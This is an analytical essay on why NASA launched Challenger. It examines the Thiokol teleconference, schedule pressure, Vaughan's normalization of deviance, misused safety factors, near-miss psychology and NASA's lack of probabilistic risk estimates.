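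At some point Mulloy made the remark about April that has become the most quoted evidence of schedule pressure. In the version that reached the press, he asked Thiokol whether it expected him to wait until April to launch. Mulloy didn't remember the wording and doubted that anyone outside Kennedy had heard it. In his account, NASA had no launch rule for joint temperature, Thiokol was proposing one on the eve of a launch after 24 successful flights, and NASA might not be able to fly until April under such a rule.

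Mulloy's version is still good evidence that the schedule was on his mind. Waiting for one cold morning to pass would have caused only a short delay, and in the first call Thiokol had suggested launching around noon or in the afternoon. A permanent minimum of 53°F would have been much more disruptive because it could hold up launches every winter, in a program that was trying to reach two a month.

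### The caucus and the reversal

At about 10:30 p.m. Kilminster asked for five minutes to talk privately, but the caucus lasted about half an hour. Around ten engineers took part, along with four senior managers: Lund, Kilminster, Calvin Wiggins and Jerald Mason, who ran the Utah operation.

Mason began by saying that they had to make a management decision. Two engineers, Arnold Thompson and Boisjoly, kept objecting. Thompson walked to the managers' end of the table and sketched the joint, but stopped when he saw he was not getting through. Boisjoly showed them photographs of soot that had blown past the rings on earlier flights, and he gave up too. Mason then asked Lund to take off his engineering hat and put on his management hat. According to Boisjoly, no engineer spoke in favor of launching, and the managers drew up the new recommendation without asking for his view.

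The Thiokol managers agreed on two reasons for recommending launch. The first was that tests had shown a primary ring could lose about three times as much rubber as on the worst previous flight and still seal. The second was that the secondary ring would seal if the primary did not. This second reason is hard to reconcile with Mulloy's argument earlier that evening, when he defended the launch by pointing out that the joint officially had a single seal.

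Meanwhile, McDonald was arguing with Mulloy and Reinartz at Kennedy. He understood that the motor was qualified only for temperatures between 40°F and 90°F. Mulloy replied that the 40°F limit applied to the average temperature of the fuel, which was 55°F. McDonald called this asinine, because such a large mass of fuel would cool only a few degrees even if the air stayed at 100 below zero for several hours. He said he would not want to explain the decision to a board of inquiry if anything went wrong.

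The call resumed at about 11 p.m., and Kilminster read out the recommendation to launch. Reinartz asked whether anyone disagreed, and nobody spoke up. Hardy asked for the recommendation in writing, and Kilminster signed and faxed it.

The participants remembered the evening differently. Lund and Mason described the managers' final discussion as calm and rational, and Hardy thought the questioning was no tougher than in many earlier reviews. Mulloy denied that Marshall had told Thiokol to reconsider. Mason said Marshall's comments had made little difference to him. Lund, whose vote mattered most because he headed engineering, said Hardy's reaction had made him wonder what he had missed.

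### What the top officials never heard

At about 11:30 p.m. Mulloy and Reinartz called Aldrich. They told him that rough seas were keeping the recovery ships away from the area where the boosters would come down, so NASA might lose some parachutes and other hardware. Aldrich decided to go ahead. Mulloy and Reinartz did not tell him that Thiokol's engineers had spent the evening arguing against the launch.

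Mulloy explained that Thiokol and Marshall had settled the matter at their own level, and that the launch broke no written rule and needed no waiver. General Kutyna, one of the commissioners, replied that if he had just spent two hours arguing with Boeing about whether a wing would fall off, he would at least mention it to the pilot. At about 5 a.m. Mulloy and Reinartz told Lucas that Thiokol had raised a concern and that they had resolved it. Lucas was not in the chain of officials who approved the launch, and he did not pass on what they told him.

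Aldrich, Moore, the launch director Gene Thomas and the director of Kennedy all testified that they had not known of Thiokol's objections. Thomas was sure he would not have launched below 53°F if he had known. The Commission thought it "highly unlikely" that fully informed officials would have launched. But the officials testified after seven people had died, when it would have been very hard to say anything else.

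### Who had to prove what

In an ordinary readiness review, the contractor had to show that its hardware was fit to fly. Boisjoly and Lund testified that on 27 January the burden of proof was reversed. "We had to prove to them that we weren't ready," Lund said. That night he and his colleagues looked for proof that the motor would fail, couldn't find it, and took this as a reason to launch. He did not notice the reversal until days later.

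Neither side had the data to prove its case, so the decision depended on which side had to prove it. Thiokol had no test in which a full-size joint failed in the cold, and Mulloy could not show that the joint would work. He cited two tests at 30°F in which a full-size ring had sealed, but in a laboratory device rather than a real joint. The coldest test he knew of with both putty and rings was a motor firing at 40°F, and technicians had worked on the putty beforehand. Under the normal rule, these gaps would have stopped the launch.

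Feynman pointed out during the hearings that Thiokol could never have met the reversed standard. Only one of Challenger's six field joints failed, so a proof that the joints would fail in the cold would have been wrong about the other five. The engineers believed that the cold made failure more likely, but an organization that demands certainty cannot take such a belief into account, so it treats a risk of 1 in 6 per joint the same as a risk of zero. In this way, pressure to fly can lower an organization's working estimate of a risk without anyone lying about it.

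It is less clear that the schedule caused the reversal. Marshall's reviewers habitually attacked whatever argument a contractor made, which protected the crew when the contractor argued for flying but endangered them when it argued against. But Lund said he had never heard such comments from Marshall before, which suggests that its managers were harder on a recommendation to wait than on the usual recommendation to fly.

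### Where the House Committee disagreed

The House Committee reviewed the Commission's evidence and heard 60 witnesses of its own. It accepted most of the Commission's findings, including that the joint caused the accident and that Marshall should have relayed the engineers' concerns. It also found that Marshall's first reaction had led Thiokol's managers to discount sound engineering judgment.

The Commission wrote that customer commitments "may occasionally have obscured engineering concerns". The Committee found, more bluntly, that the drive for 24 flights a year had "directly contributed to unsafe launch operations". It said that it, the rest of Congress and the administration had helped create the schedule pressure.

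The Commission and the Committee disagreed mainly about communication. The Commission thought the decision process had failed because crucial information did not reach top officials. The Committee thought the fundamental problem was several years of poor technical decisions by senior people at NASA and Thiokol, who had plenty of information about the joint. Thiokol had briefed NASA headquarters on the O-rings in August 1985, and nobody suggested grounding the shuttle. The Committee found no evidence that telling Aldrich or Moore about the teleconference would have changed the outcome.

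Events on the morning of the launch lend some support to the Committee's view. Water left running to keep the pipes from freezing had covered the launch tower in ice. Rockwell, which built the orbiter, told NASA that it could not predict where the ice would go when the engines lit. Aldrich relied on calculations by NASA's own engineers and launched. In the Commission's view, the officials had not clearly understood how worried Rockwell was, but they went ahead knowing that a major contractor was uneasy.

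The Committee praised Thiokol's engineers for trying to stop the launch, but it also criticized them. They had a year after the cold flight of January 1985 to propose a minimum temperature. If they had presented their objection on 27 January as a new launch rule, Aldrich would have had to hear it. But the Committee did not think the engineers should have had to prove that the joint would fail. Boisjoly was Thiokol's recognized expert on the seals, and the Committee thought his judgment should have stood until someone produced evidence against it.

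### The years before that night

Pressure on one evening cannot explain why NASA and Thiokol had repeatedly approved the same joint for flight. The first O-ring damage, in November 1981, and the waiver of March 1983 both came well before schedule pressure peaked. Managers also did not always give in to the schedule. NASA had called off a launch because of wind on the day of the teleconference.

The engineers had not opposed the earlier flights, either. One of Boisjoly's charts that evening gave the reasons for continuing to fly, and he testified that he had been comfortable with those reasons under normal conditions. He objected to flying in colder weather than the program had experienced. The sociologist Diane Vaughan, who later studied the decision in detail, rejected the idea that managers had knowingly traded safety for the schedule.

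Defenders of the pressure account reply that the pressure had existed for years before the teleconference, when engineers openly resisted it. The House Committee found that engineers at NASA and Thiokol had recognized the problem early enough to build new joints before the accident, and that schedules and costs had taken priority over safety. According to an April 1985 entry in the system that tracked the O-ring problem, the solution would "not involve a radical design change", at NASA's request. This left the engineers to look for better rubber, a different ring size or better putty. NASA then chose a 27-month program of corrections and kept flying in the meantime.

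Thiokol's own efforts were halfhearted. In October 1985 Ebeling began a weekly report with the word "HELP!" and complained that others in the company were delaying the O-ring task force "by every possible means". Only eight to ten engineers were really committed to it. Ebeling blamed paperwork and uncooperative departments, and he agreed with Marshall that Thiokol did not know how to run a development program. His report shows that the company did not treat the joint as urgent, but not that the launch schedule was the reason.

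The reply convincingly explains why NASA did not stop flying to redesign the joint. A redesign would have grounded the fleet or slowed it badly, and NASA was already far behind its promises. The reply is less convincing about the estimates. NASA's failure figure for the boosters did fall as pressure for more flights grew, but it came from the plutonium study, where NASA had a separate reason to want a low number. Schedule pressure also does not explain why Boisjoly, who had no schedule to defend and had warned his superiors about the joint in July 1985, was still willing to see it fly in warm weather six months later.

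## The view that the damage came to be accepted step by step

Diane Vaughan argues in *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996) that Boisjoly and his colleagues gradually came to regard some O-ring damage as normal, which would help explain his willingness to keep flying in warm weather. In her account, engineers and managers together accepted a small departure from the design, took the safe flight that followed as support for their judgment, and then accepted a further departure. She calls this process the normalization of deviance and attributes the accident to a mistake rather than misconduct.

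In *Theorizing disaster*, Vaughan (2004) describes how she set out to study misconduct and picked the Challenger case because the Commission seemed to have caught managers breaking rules. In the thirteenth month, she checked three of the most controversial violations against NASA's procedures and concluded that the managers had complied. She dropped her hypothesis of misconduct and reconstructed the decisions about the boosters from 1977 onward, using NASA's documents and the transcripts of 160 interviews by government investigators.

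### A repeated cycle

Vaughan found the same sequence of five steps before launch after launch:

1. Engineers found a signal of possible danger, such as a burned O-ring.
2. An official act acknowledged the danger.
3. Engineers reviewed the evidence.
4. A second official act accepted the risk.
5. The shuttle flew.

The engineers did serious analysis in the third step. The problem was that in each review they compared the new damage with what had been accepted in the previous one, so the limit could drift far from the original design without anyone deciding to make a large change.

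Vaughan therefore objects to Feynman's comparison with Russian roulette, as does the Columbia Accident Investigation Board (2003), which investigated the later shuttle accident. The board pointed out that someone playing Russian roulette knows he may die, whereas people at NASA thought their analysis had shown the flights to be safe. The board's view isn't independent of Vaughan's, because she joined its staff and wrote a chapter of its report, as *NASA Revisited* (Vaughan, 2006) recounts. The objection fairly describes what people at NASA felt, but Feynman was attacking the inference from past survival to future safety, which is just as weak when people make it sincerely.

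Vaughan's explanation of why the cycle continued has three parts. The first, which she calls the production of culture, is that the people working most closely on the boosters came to share a belief that the joint was an acceptable risk. The way the evidence reached them made this belief easy to form. Several clean flights might follow one with a damaged ring, suggesting that a repair had worked. Some damage seemed to come from freak conditions that were unlikely to return. Later the damage became so common that it looked normal for the shuttle.

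The paperwork encouraged the same belief. Feynman was astonished to find the words "acceptable risk" on the booster charts, but Vaughan found them on the charts for other shuttle parts too. Before the first launch, NASA had instructed engineers in writing to make each part as safe as they could and then decide whether the remaining risk was acceptable. More than 700 parts had the same criticality ranking as the boosters.

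Vaughan takes this argument too far when she applies it to Boisjoly's memo of July 1985. She holds that "catastrophe" was a routine category at NASA and that he was merely stating the known consequence of a failed seal. But Boisjoly went beyond routine wording when he wrote of his "honest and very real fear" of losing a flight and the launch pad with it. He also wrote that if a field joint's primary ring failed to seal, whether the joint held would be a jump ball.

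The second part is the culture of production. Engineers learn in their training and first jobs to expect deadlines and tight budgets, so they treat compromises between cost, schedule and safety as ordinary work. The chief engineer of the booster project told Vaughan that a redesign required proof that the existing design was unsafe, and that nobody had presented any. A booster manager told her that he spent far more time on the parachutes than on the joints, because a booster that sank was expensive, while on the joints "we were just eroding O-rings."

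On this view, schedule pressure mostly determined which problems got time and money. Vaughan points out in *System Effects* that NASA did stop flying for faults that could plainly destroy a shuttle, including a cracked fuel duct in a main engine. The booster engineers who opposed Challenger's launch had once caused a two-month delay. These cases are evidence against the schedule always taking priority, but they fit the idea that it took priority whenever a danger looked ambiguous.

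Vaughan calls the third part structural secrecy. Doubts disappeared on their way up the organization without anyone having to hide them. Officials at the top knew that O-rings were burning, but they depended on the booster group to tell them what it meant. At the lowest level of the Flight Readiness Review, engineers brought thick packets of charts and argued for a day. By the top level, they had about two pages and ten minutes. NASA's safety staff depended on funding from the programs they oversaw and could not run their own tests, and an outside safety panel visited only occasionally.

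### From a joint that closed to a joint that opened

*An Accident Rooted in History*, a chapter of the report by the Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident, gives enough detail to check Vaughan's account against the record. The original standard required the joint to close more tightly under pressure. The 1977 water test showed that it opened instead, by up to 0.052 inches according to Thompson, the Thiokol engineer.

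Ray, the Marshall engineer, reported in October 1977 that "no change" was unacceptable, and he recommended redesigning the tang and tightening the clevis dimensions. (Vaughan accuses the Commission of turning this into a condemnation of the whole design, although this chapter of its report quotes him correctly.) In January 1978 Ray drafted a memo for his superior, Miller, who wrote that he saw no valid reason not to design to accepted standards. Investigators found no reply. A second memo, a year later, warned that the joint made the primary ring work in a way that violated industry and government practice.

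In February 1979 Ray took the data to two O-ring manufacturers. Officials at one, Precision Rubber Products, told him that the gap was larger than any in their experience and that NASA should consider a different kind of seal. No records show that anyone told Thiokol about the visits.

NASA settled for thicker rings and thicker shims, the metal strips that tightened the fit of the joint. In 1980 a committee reviewing the whole shuttle asked for full-scale tests of the field joint. NASA replied that its specialists had found the safety factors adequate and that existing and planned tests were enough. The thicker rings and shims were a real repair, and Ray joined the team that carried it out, so managers did not ignore their engineer at this first step. But NASA now accepted that the joint could open under pressure, as long as the rings could still follow the movement.

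### From two seals to one

The 1R label of November 1980 set the next standard, which was that the secondary ring would hold if the primary failed. The wording of the entry cast doubt on this, as Aldrich later acknowledged when he read it and told investigators, "I would call it [criticality] 1."

Marshall gave up the claim of a full backup in December 1982, after tests at high pressure and on a new, lighter booster case. The joint no longer met the program's single-failure rule, so Howard McIntosh of Thiokol wrote a justification for flying with one working seal. He cited the Titan's record, leak tests, the water tests and firings on the test stand. He also argued that the secondary ring might still work, citing a measurement that suggested the joint moved too little to unseat it. McIntosh told investigators that he had thought the joint "was already 1R."

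NASA completed the change in March 1983 by granting the joint a waiver from the rule, which otherwise stayed in force. Aldrich and his colleague Richard Kohrs said NASA had approved the waiver so that the next shuttle could fly, but Weeks, who signed it, denied any connection. If Aldrich and Kohrs were right, schedule pressure helped set a precedent that later reviewers treated as an engineering judgment, and the waiver was a result of pressure as well as a step in the gradual acceptance of damage.

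### From no erosion to a permitted depth

The design called for no hot gas to reach the O-rings, but after the second flight, in November 1981, inspectors found that gas had eroded a primary O-ring in the right booster by 0.053 inches. Nobody reported this at the top-level review for the third flight or entered it in Marshall's system for tracking problems. Thiokol did study the erosion, and in April 1983 it blamed jets of gas through holes in the putty.

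The first acceptance of erosion therefore doesn't fit Vaughan's five steps very well. Her second step, official acknowledgment, was missing, at least where senior officials would have seen it. NASA kept flying without an explanation and gave its formal reasoning later.

Two primary O-rings burned on the February 1984 flight, one in a field joint and one in a nozzle joint, where the exhaust nozzle meets the booster. Thiokol calculated that a gas jet could erode a ring by at most 0.090 inches. In a laboratory test, a ring with 0.095 inches cut away had still sealed at 3,000 pounds per square inch. Marshall concluded in its tracking entry that the erosion was not a constraint on future launches, and on 30 March NASA headquarters approved the next flight while "accepting the possibility of some O-ring erosion."

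This set a numerical limit on damage that had previously been prohibited. Some engineers immediately questioned the change. Keith Coates of Marshall complained that Thiokol had not shown how well an eroded ring would seal, and he called its plan for solving the problem very weak. George Morefield, the chief engineer of another booster contractor, wrote to Mulloy that the Titan had flown more than a thousand pressure joints without a failure. He thought the shuttle's joint was more likely to fail than the Titan's. Headquarters ordered a review of the seals, but Thiokol and Marshall did not deliver the final answer until August 1985.

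The damage then became routine, partly because NASA raised the pressure of the leak test on the rings. The higher pressure kept the putty from hiding a bad ring, but it also blew more holes in the putty. During the first nine flights, when the test used lower pressures, inspectors found only one damaged ring in a field joint. After NASA raised the pressure to 200 pounds per square inch, they found erosion, blow-by or signs of heat in a field joint on six of the next 15 flights. As the test pressure for the nozzle joints went up in two stages, the share of flights with damage in those joints rose from 12 percent to 56 percent, and then to 88 percent.

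Thiokol and NASA knew about this side effect. They kept the higher pressure because they considered an unverified ring worse than a scorched one. That may have been a reasonable choice, but it gave them a familiar explanation for every scorched ring and made the next one less alarming.

### From a calculated limit to past experience

The 0.090-inch limit applied to a ring that had sealed, so it did not cover the damage from the cold flight of January 1985. On that flight, gas blew past the primary ring in a field joint and, for the first time, heated the secondary ring. Thiokol reviewed the damage before the next flight and concluded that the condition was "not desirable but is acceptable." It reasoned in part that the secondary ring would work even if damaged, although NASA had officially stopped relying on that ring more than two years earlier.

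By then, reviewers were asking whether new damage was consistent with the damage already on record, so past damage helped justify accepting more. The Columbia board compared this body of experience to an elastic waistband that stretched to fit each larger departure from the design.

The standard for acceptable damage loosened further after the April 1985 flight. When Thiokol opened a nozzle joint from that flight, it found that the primary ring had lost 0.171 inches and had never sealed. The secondary ring had lost 0.032 inches but held. Thiokol had calculated a maximum loss of 0.090 inches, which a newer analysis had lowered to 0.070. Mulloy explained that these figures assumed the primary ring would seal. He and his colleagues concluded that the ring had been bad from the start and that the leak test, still done at the lower pressure on that joint, had missed it. They raised the test pressure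 for later flights.

Mulloy also imposed the launch constraint of July 1985, but only for the nozzle joint. Sally Ride asked him why the failed prediction had not made him doubt the similar analysis of the field joint. He replied that the field joints already had the stronger leak test. His reply addressed badly installed rings but not rings that failed to seal for some other reason.

Thiokol had evidence of another reason from bench tests reported that June, in which engineers moved a metal plate away from a squeezed ring about as fast as the joint would open. At 100°F the ring kept touching the plate. At 75°F it lost contact for 2.4 seconds, about four times as long as the real joint took to finish opening, and at 50°F it had not regained contact after ten minutes. This mattered most for the secondary ring. In August, Thiokol and Marshall told headquarters that the lack of a good secondary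 seal in the field joint was "most critical," and that it was safe to keep flying.

Vaughan's defense of the waived constraint is weaker than her general account. She argues that the Commission misunderstood NASA's terms, that a constraint called for an extra review, and that a waiver was a signed exception showing that people had followed the rules. Mulloy described his duty in much the same way. But under Marshall's own 1980 definition, an open problem this serious barred launch until engineers had fixed it or had good reason to conclude that it would not occur on the next flight. Nobody expected the erosion to stop. NASA also required managers to report such constraints to Level II, and Marshall did not. If Mulloy believed he was following procedure, the procedure in use no longer matched the written one.

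The final change was administrative. In December 1985 Marshall asked Thiokol to close problems that had been open for more than six months. Russell supplied 17 reasons for closing the O-ring problem, although his task force was still trying to solve it. When the Commission asked why, he replied, "Because I was asked to do it." On 23 January 1986, five days before Challenger's last launch, someone at Marshall marked the problem closed. Mulloy called the closure an error and said it was why the constraint had not come up in the readiness review. But the final review had taken place on 15 January, eight days before the closure, so the closure cannot be the explanation. An entry of 18 December, which recorded Thiokol's request to close the problem, may have kept the constraint out of the review.

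### How well the record fits

The record supports Vaughan's main point. Commissioner Robert Hotz suggested to Mulloy that NASA had raised its limits as the damage got worse, and Mulloy agreed that it had done so when a primary ring failed to seal. In the field joints, the deepest erosion NASA ever found in a primary ring was the 0.053 inches lost on the second flight, so the common belief that each flight burned the rings a little deeper is wrong for those joints. Damage did become more frequent and take new forms, and the reasons for accepting it became weaker.

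Vaughan's account also explains the decision to keep flying better than it explains the thousandfold gap between the failure estimates. If managers and engineers came to accept the risk together, we would expect their estimates to be close. The estimates could still differ, because people can agree that a risk is acceptable without agreeing on how large it is. An engineer might have thought a 1 in 100 risk acceptable for an experimental vehicle, while a manager took "acceptable" to mean about as safe as an airliner.

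Structural secrecy could explain an optimistic estimate at headquarters, but it explains Lovingood's much less well. He worked with the engine engineers whose estimates were hundreds of times higher than his, and his testimony shows that he understood the booster joint in detail. Estimates from people this well informed need another explanation.

### The "safety factor of three"

When officials considered whether Challenger could fly despite the erosion of January 1985, they noted that gas had burned through only a third of the ring's radius. In tests, a ring had failed only when cut about one radius deep. They called this ratio a safety factor of three, and Thiokol's managers relied on the same comparison the night before the launch.

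Feynman thought this reversed the meaning of "safety factor." A bridge designed to carry three times its expected load has a safety factor of three, which allows for heavier traffic than planned or hidden flaws in the steel. If a beam cracks a third of the way through under the expected load, the bridge has no safety factor, even if it's still standing. The O-rings were not supposed to erode, so any erosion meant the design had failed in a way nobody fully understood.

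The size of the supposed margin also depended on which depths people compared. The table uses figures from the Commission's hearings and documents, including one from a test in which a ring still sealed after 0.125 inches had been cut away.

| Cut that a test ring survived | Erosion it is compared with | Ratio |
|---|---|---|
| 0.095 inches | 0.090 inches, the calculated maximum in 1984 | 1.06 |
| 0.125 inches | 0.090 inches, the same maximum | 1.4 |
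| 0.125 inches | 0.053 inches, the worst found in a field joint | 2.4 |
| 0.125 inches | 0.171 inches, the worst found in a nozzle joint | 0.7 |

Mulloy told the Commission that the margin was about two and a half, using the third comparison. Alton Keel, a Commission staff member, reminded him that the readiness reviews had relied on the first comparison, which left a margin of about 5 percent.

Even that small margin depended on the calculation being right. To predict how much rubber a jet would remove, the engineers fitted a curve to data on a similar material. Some data points lay at twice the value of the curve, so Feynman thought that this uncertainty alone made erosion of twice the predicted depth quite possible. That would be 0.180 inches instead of 0.090, far more than the test rings had survived. Such a calculation also could not account for blow-by, in which a ring could fail with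 little or no erosion.

### Why safe landings were reassuring

Experiments by Robin Dillon and Catherine Tinsley help explain why competent people could find this reasoning persuasive. Dillon and Tinsley define a near miss as an event in which only chance prevented a failure. In *How Near-Misses Influence Decision Making Under Risk* (2008), they argue that organizations have trouble learning from near misses because managers count them as successes and feel safer afterward.

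Dillon and Tinsley distinguish between the risk people feel and the risk they would calculate. In one experiment, they showed participants data on failures and gave one group an additional paragraph about near misses. Because both groups had the failure data, this design separates its effect from that of the near-miss story.

Tinsley, Dillon and Matthew Cronin extended this work in 2012. They report, in an abstract quoted in Schneier's *The Effects of Near Misses on Risk Decision-Making* (2015), that people who see a near miss as a disaster that did not occur underestimate later danger and make riskier decisions. They found this among people with different amounts of real experience of hazards, and in decisions about whether to evacuate a home before a hurricane, take a Caribbean cruise in hurricane season or drill for oil in deep water.

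The effect depends on how people interpret the near miss, and the flight of January 1985 was interpreted in two ways. Boisjoly saw the soot behind the primary ring as evidence that the joint had nearly failed. The reviewers saw a joint that had held, with damage consistent with earlier flights. The experiments make the reviewers' interpretation psychologically plausible, but they can't show that it caused NASA's decisions, and their participants had not spent years defending an earlier judgment in front of colleagues.

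The safe returns also gave little statistical reassurance. Inspectors found erosion, blow-by or signs of heat on an O-ring in the field joints after seven of the 24 flights. At the usual 95 percent confidence level, seven safe returns are consistent with a chance of disaster as high as about 35 percent on a flight with such damage.

### Turbine blades and flight software

Feynman looked at the main engines partly to find out whether standards had slipped only on the boosters, and he found that they had slipped on the engines too. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which certifies aircraft engines, required two sample engines to run without failure for twice the period it would certify. NASA apparently began with the same rule for the shuttle's engines, but it replaced so many parts between flights that it had to apply the rule to components, such as the high-pressure fuel pump, instead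 of whole engines.

Turbine blades in that pump then began to crack. The FAA counted a crack as a failure. Engineers estimated that blades lasted about twice as long at the power setting used in flight as at full power, so they converted all running time to seconds at full power. The earliest cracks appeared at 1,375 seconds. The original margin would have limited the blades to about half that time, but NASA set the limit at the full 1,375 seconds.

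The limit's defenders pointed to a turbine that had run for 3,800 seconds without cracking, and called the limit conservative because it was less than half that time, or 1,900 seconds. Feynman replied that two other turbines had run at least as long and had 17 cracked blades between them, so the factor of two had disappeared. Inspectors had found the first crack at 1,375 seconds, but it could have formed at any time after their previous inspection at 1,100 seconds, and later tests did find cracks at 1,150. The limit mattered for Challenger because one of its engines was due to finish the flight very close to it.

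NASA finally counted only broken blades as failures, not cracked ones. By that definition, no engine had failed. The argument was that cracks grew slowly, so inspectors could replace damaged blades between flights. Feynman conceded that this might be true. Three engines had run for about 3,000 seconds with a few cracked blades without a blade breaking.

Vaughan's concept is hardest to apply in cases like this because engineers are supposed to revise their standards as they learn. She told Davies (1996), in *Risk in the rules*, that shuttle engineers had to learn by doing because no test could reproduce all the forces of a flight. The FAA was considering a similar allowance for slow-growing cracks, but only where engineers had analyzed the growth using established models, thoroughly tested materials and conditions within known experience. The shuttle engine met none of those requirements.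 One way to tell learning from drift, then, is to check whether an organization can justify its new limit without relying on the flights that happened to survive.

Feynman saw no such drift in the flight software. Programmers checked each new line of code, then larger sections and finally the complete system. A separate group then tested the finished product as a skeptical customer would, looking for faults in the programmers' work. Any error it found counted as serious, even though no shuttle had been in danger, and the error's origin was studied. The group had found such errors only about six times. Managers had recently suggested cutting back these expensive tests because the software had done so well, and Feynman urged NASA to refuse.

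The programmers worked for the same agency and served the same crowded launch schedule, so production pressure alone does not make standards slip. Unlike the booster engineers, who learned most from flights that carried people, the programmers could run realistic tests on the ground as often as they liked. They also had independent testers with their own evidence, which NASA's safety staff lacked, according to Vaughan. Good checking kept people from counting a discovered error as a success, though a fatal fault was still possible.

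NASA was less strict about the sensors that fed the computers. Certain temperature sensors failed from time to time, and NASA was still using them 18 months after the problem came to light. Two then failed at once, forcing NASA to call off a launch. It used the same kind of sensor again on a later flight.

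## The view that NASA lacked a method for estimating rare failures

Another explanation of the gap is that NASA had a thorough procedure for listing what could go wrong but none for working out how likely each failure was, so a manager who had to give a number could only guess. This explanation takes Lovingood at his word. When Feynman asked him for the chance of an engine failure, he first answered that he could not quantify it. On this view, neither the schedule nor years of scorched O-rings distorted NASA's estimate, because NASA did not have one.

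The main evidence for this view is the National Research Council's *Post-Challenger Evaluation of Space Shuttle Risk Assessment and Management* (1988). The Council, which advises the US government on science and engineering, set up a committee after the Rogers Commission called for an outside audit of NASA's safety reviews. Over 14 months the committee, chaired by retired Air Force general Alton Slay, visited NASA centers and contractors, sat in on review meetings and read the paperwork.

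### A list of dangers without probabilities

NASA's main tool was the failure modes and effects analysis. For each piece of flight hardware, engineers listed the ways it could fail and the worst effect each failure could have. If a failure could cause the loss of the shuttle or its crew, the part went on the critical items list as Criticality 1 or 1R. The design engineers then usually wrote a "retention rationale", an argument for flying with the part anyway, which NASA's boards relied on when deciding whether to grant a waiver.

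No step in this procedure required anyone to ask how likely the failure was. NASA's handbook defined risk as a "chance (qualitative)". NASA acknowledged to the committee that nobody formally estimated these chances or wrote them down.

The list therefore did not distinguish the more likely failures from the less likely ones. At the time of the accident it held 2,369 items labeled Criticality 1 or 1R, and NASA's instructions treated them all alike. Managers defended this by saying that all the failures were equally catastrophic. The National Research Council considered it illogical to leave out probability, and cited nuclear power as a contrasting example. An analysis of a modern plant typically finds several million sequences of events that could melt the core, but five to ten of them account for 90 percent of the risk, so operators can concentrate on those.

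The labels also did not predict well what happened in flight. Before the accident, the orbiter had experienced 56 Criticality 1 failures, and none had the disastrous effect that the analysis assumed. Managers had seen these harmless failures and had seen the same label on a great many parts, which helps explain why they gave little weight to the relabeling of the booster joint in 1982.

After the accident NASA began to rank the items using words such as "likely" and "unlikely". An appendix to the review, the National Research Council's *An Improved Critical Item Risk Assessment Procedure*, gives an example of why words are not enough. If one part is likely to fail but its failure is unlikely to destroy the shuttle, and another is unlikely to fail but its failure probably would destroy the shuttle, nobody can tell which is more dangerous. If the first part fails once in 100 flights and 1 in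 100 of those failures destroys the shuttle, the risk is 1 in 10,000 per flight. If the second fails once in 100,000 flights and half of those failures destroy the shuttle, the risk is 1 in 200,000. With these numbers, the first part is 20 times as dangerous.

The analysis also mostly considered one failure at a time within one subsystem. A committee member traced the effects of a failure in a device that removes hydrogen from the orbiter's water supply. NASA's analysis listed two minor effects but missed that hydrogen could shut down part of the cooling system during the return to Earth. Such an analysis is poorly suited to failures like that of Challenger's joint, which resulted from a combination of cold, a tight fit and joint rotation.

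The retention rationales contained numbers. The one for the booster joint, from December 1982, reported no failures in 18 motors (three fired for qualification, five for development and ten in flight) and successful tests of 1,076 joints on the Titan rocket. It left out the differences between the two rockets' joints, the O-ring erosion on the Titan and on the shuttle's second flight, and a failure during a burst test. Nobody updated it as more rings came back damaged.

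Nobody turned the numbers into a probability either, although it would have taken only a few minutes. At the usual 95 percent standard, 18 motors without a failure are compatible with a failure rate as high as 15 percent per motor. The Titan record was much longer, with 1,076 successes, but even if the shuttle's joint had been as good, that record would have ruled out only failure rates worse than about 1 in 360 per joint. A shuttle flew with six field joints, so the evidence in the rationale was compatible with a failure on 1 flight in 60.

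Missing data could even count in a part's favor. The rationale did not mention temperature, which implied that temperature was not a problem. The committee pointed out that a lack of evidence means uncertainty, and that the right response is to run more tests if the uncertainty matters to the decision.

### Why NASA stopped calculating

At the start of the Apollo moon program, NASA generally accepted risk analysis as a way to choose some features of the missions, according to Paté-Cornell and Dillon. But the analysts used very cautious assumptions, and their results were so pessimistic that NASA turned against the method. It also feared that forecasts of astronaut deaths would reduce public support for Apollo. Several people at NASA told the National Research Council's committee that the agency had decided early in Apollo not to base decisions on numerical probabilities, and the committee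 found the same reluctance 20 years later.

Until the Challenger accident, NASA managed risk through hardware design rather than by calculating how often the hardware would fail. In their *IEEE Spectrum* article *The Space Shuttle*, Bell and Esch (1989) call the result "subjective engineering" and connect NASA's approach to political factors and a traditional engineering culture.

Designing a vehicle with backup parts and generous margins makes it safer even if no one calculates by how much, and Apollo did reach the moon this way. But this approach helps much less once a part has fallen short of its design and someone has to decide whether to fly with it. That decision depends on how likely the part is to fail, and NASA faced it repeatedly with the booster joint after 1977.

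NASA seems to have avoided calculation because it had too few flights to supply the statistics. This was a real difficulty, and Bell and Esch report that a lack of data was hampering NASA's first experiments with probabilistic methods after the accident. The National Research Council replied that Bayesian methods could combine the flights with ground tests, engineering models, data from other industries and expert judgment. The result is a curve showing how plausible each possible failure rate is. If the whole curve lies in the safe range, the organization can fly. If most of it lies in the unsafe range, the design or the procedure has to change. If it covers both ranges, only new tests will help, because the analysis has already used what the experts know.

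NASA also lacked the people to do this work. It had not hired professional statisticians or risk analysts for its safety offices, or trained its project engineers in modern statistics. It did not routinely do even trend analysis, a simple check of whether a problem is getting worse.

### Temperature and damage

The O-ring record can be used to test whether better analysis would have revealed the danger before launch. The Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident listed the joint temperature and the damage for every flight. The table orders the flights by temperature and shows only damage to field joints.

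| Joint temperature | Flights inspected | Damage to field joints |
|---|---|---|
| 53°F | 1 (January 1985) | Erosion and blow-by in two joints, with a heated secondary ring in one |
| 57°F | 1 (February 1984) | Erosion in one joint |
| 58°F | 1 (January 1986) | Erosion in one joint |
| 63°F | 1 (April 1984) | Signs of heat in one joint |
| 66 to 69°F | 6 | None |
| 70°F | 4 | Erosion in one joint on each of two flights |
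| 72 to 73°F | 2 | None |
| 75°F | 2 | Blow-by in two joints on one flight (October 1985) |
| 76 to 81°F | 5 | None |

All four flights below 65°F had damage, compared with three of the 19 warmer ones. (The Commission counted 20 warmer flights, but one of those lost its boosters at sea before anyone could inspect them.) If temperature made no difference, the chance of the four coldest flights all being among the seven with damage would be about 1 in 250. That slightly overstates the evidence, because the 65°F cutoff was chosen from the same data. The Commission went further and called damage almost certain below 65°F, but four flights cannot establish that, because they are compatible with a damage rate as low as about 47 percent.

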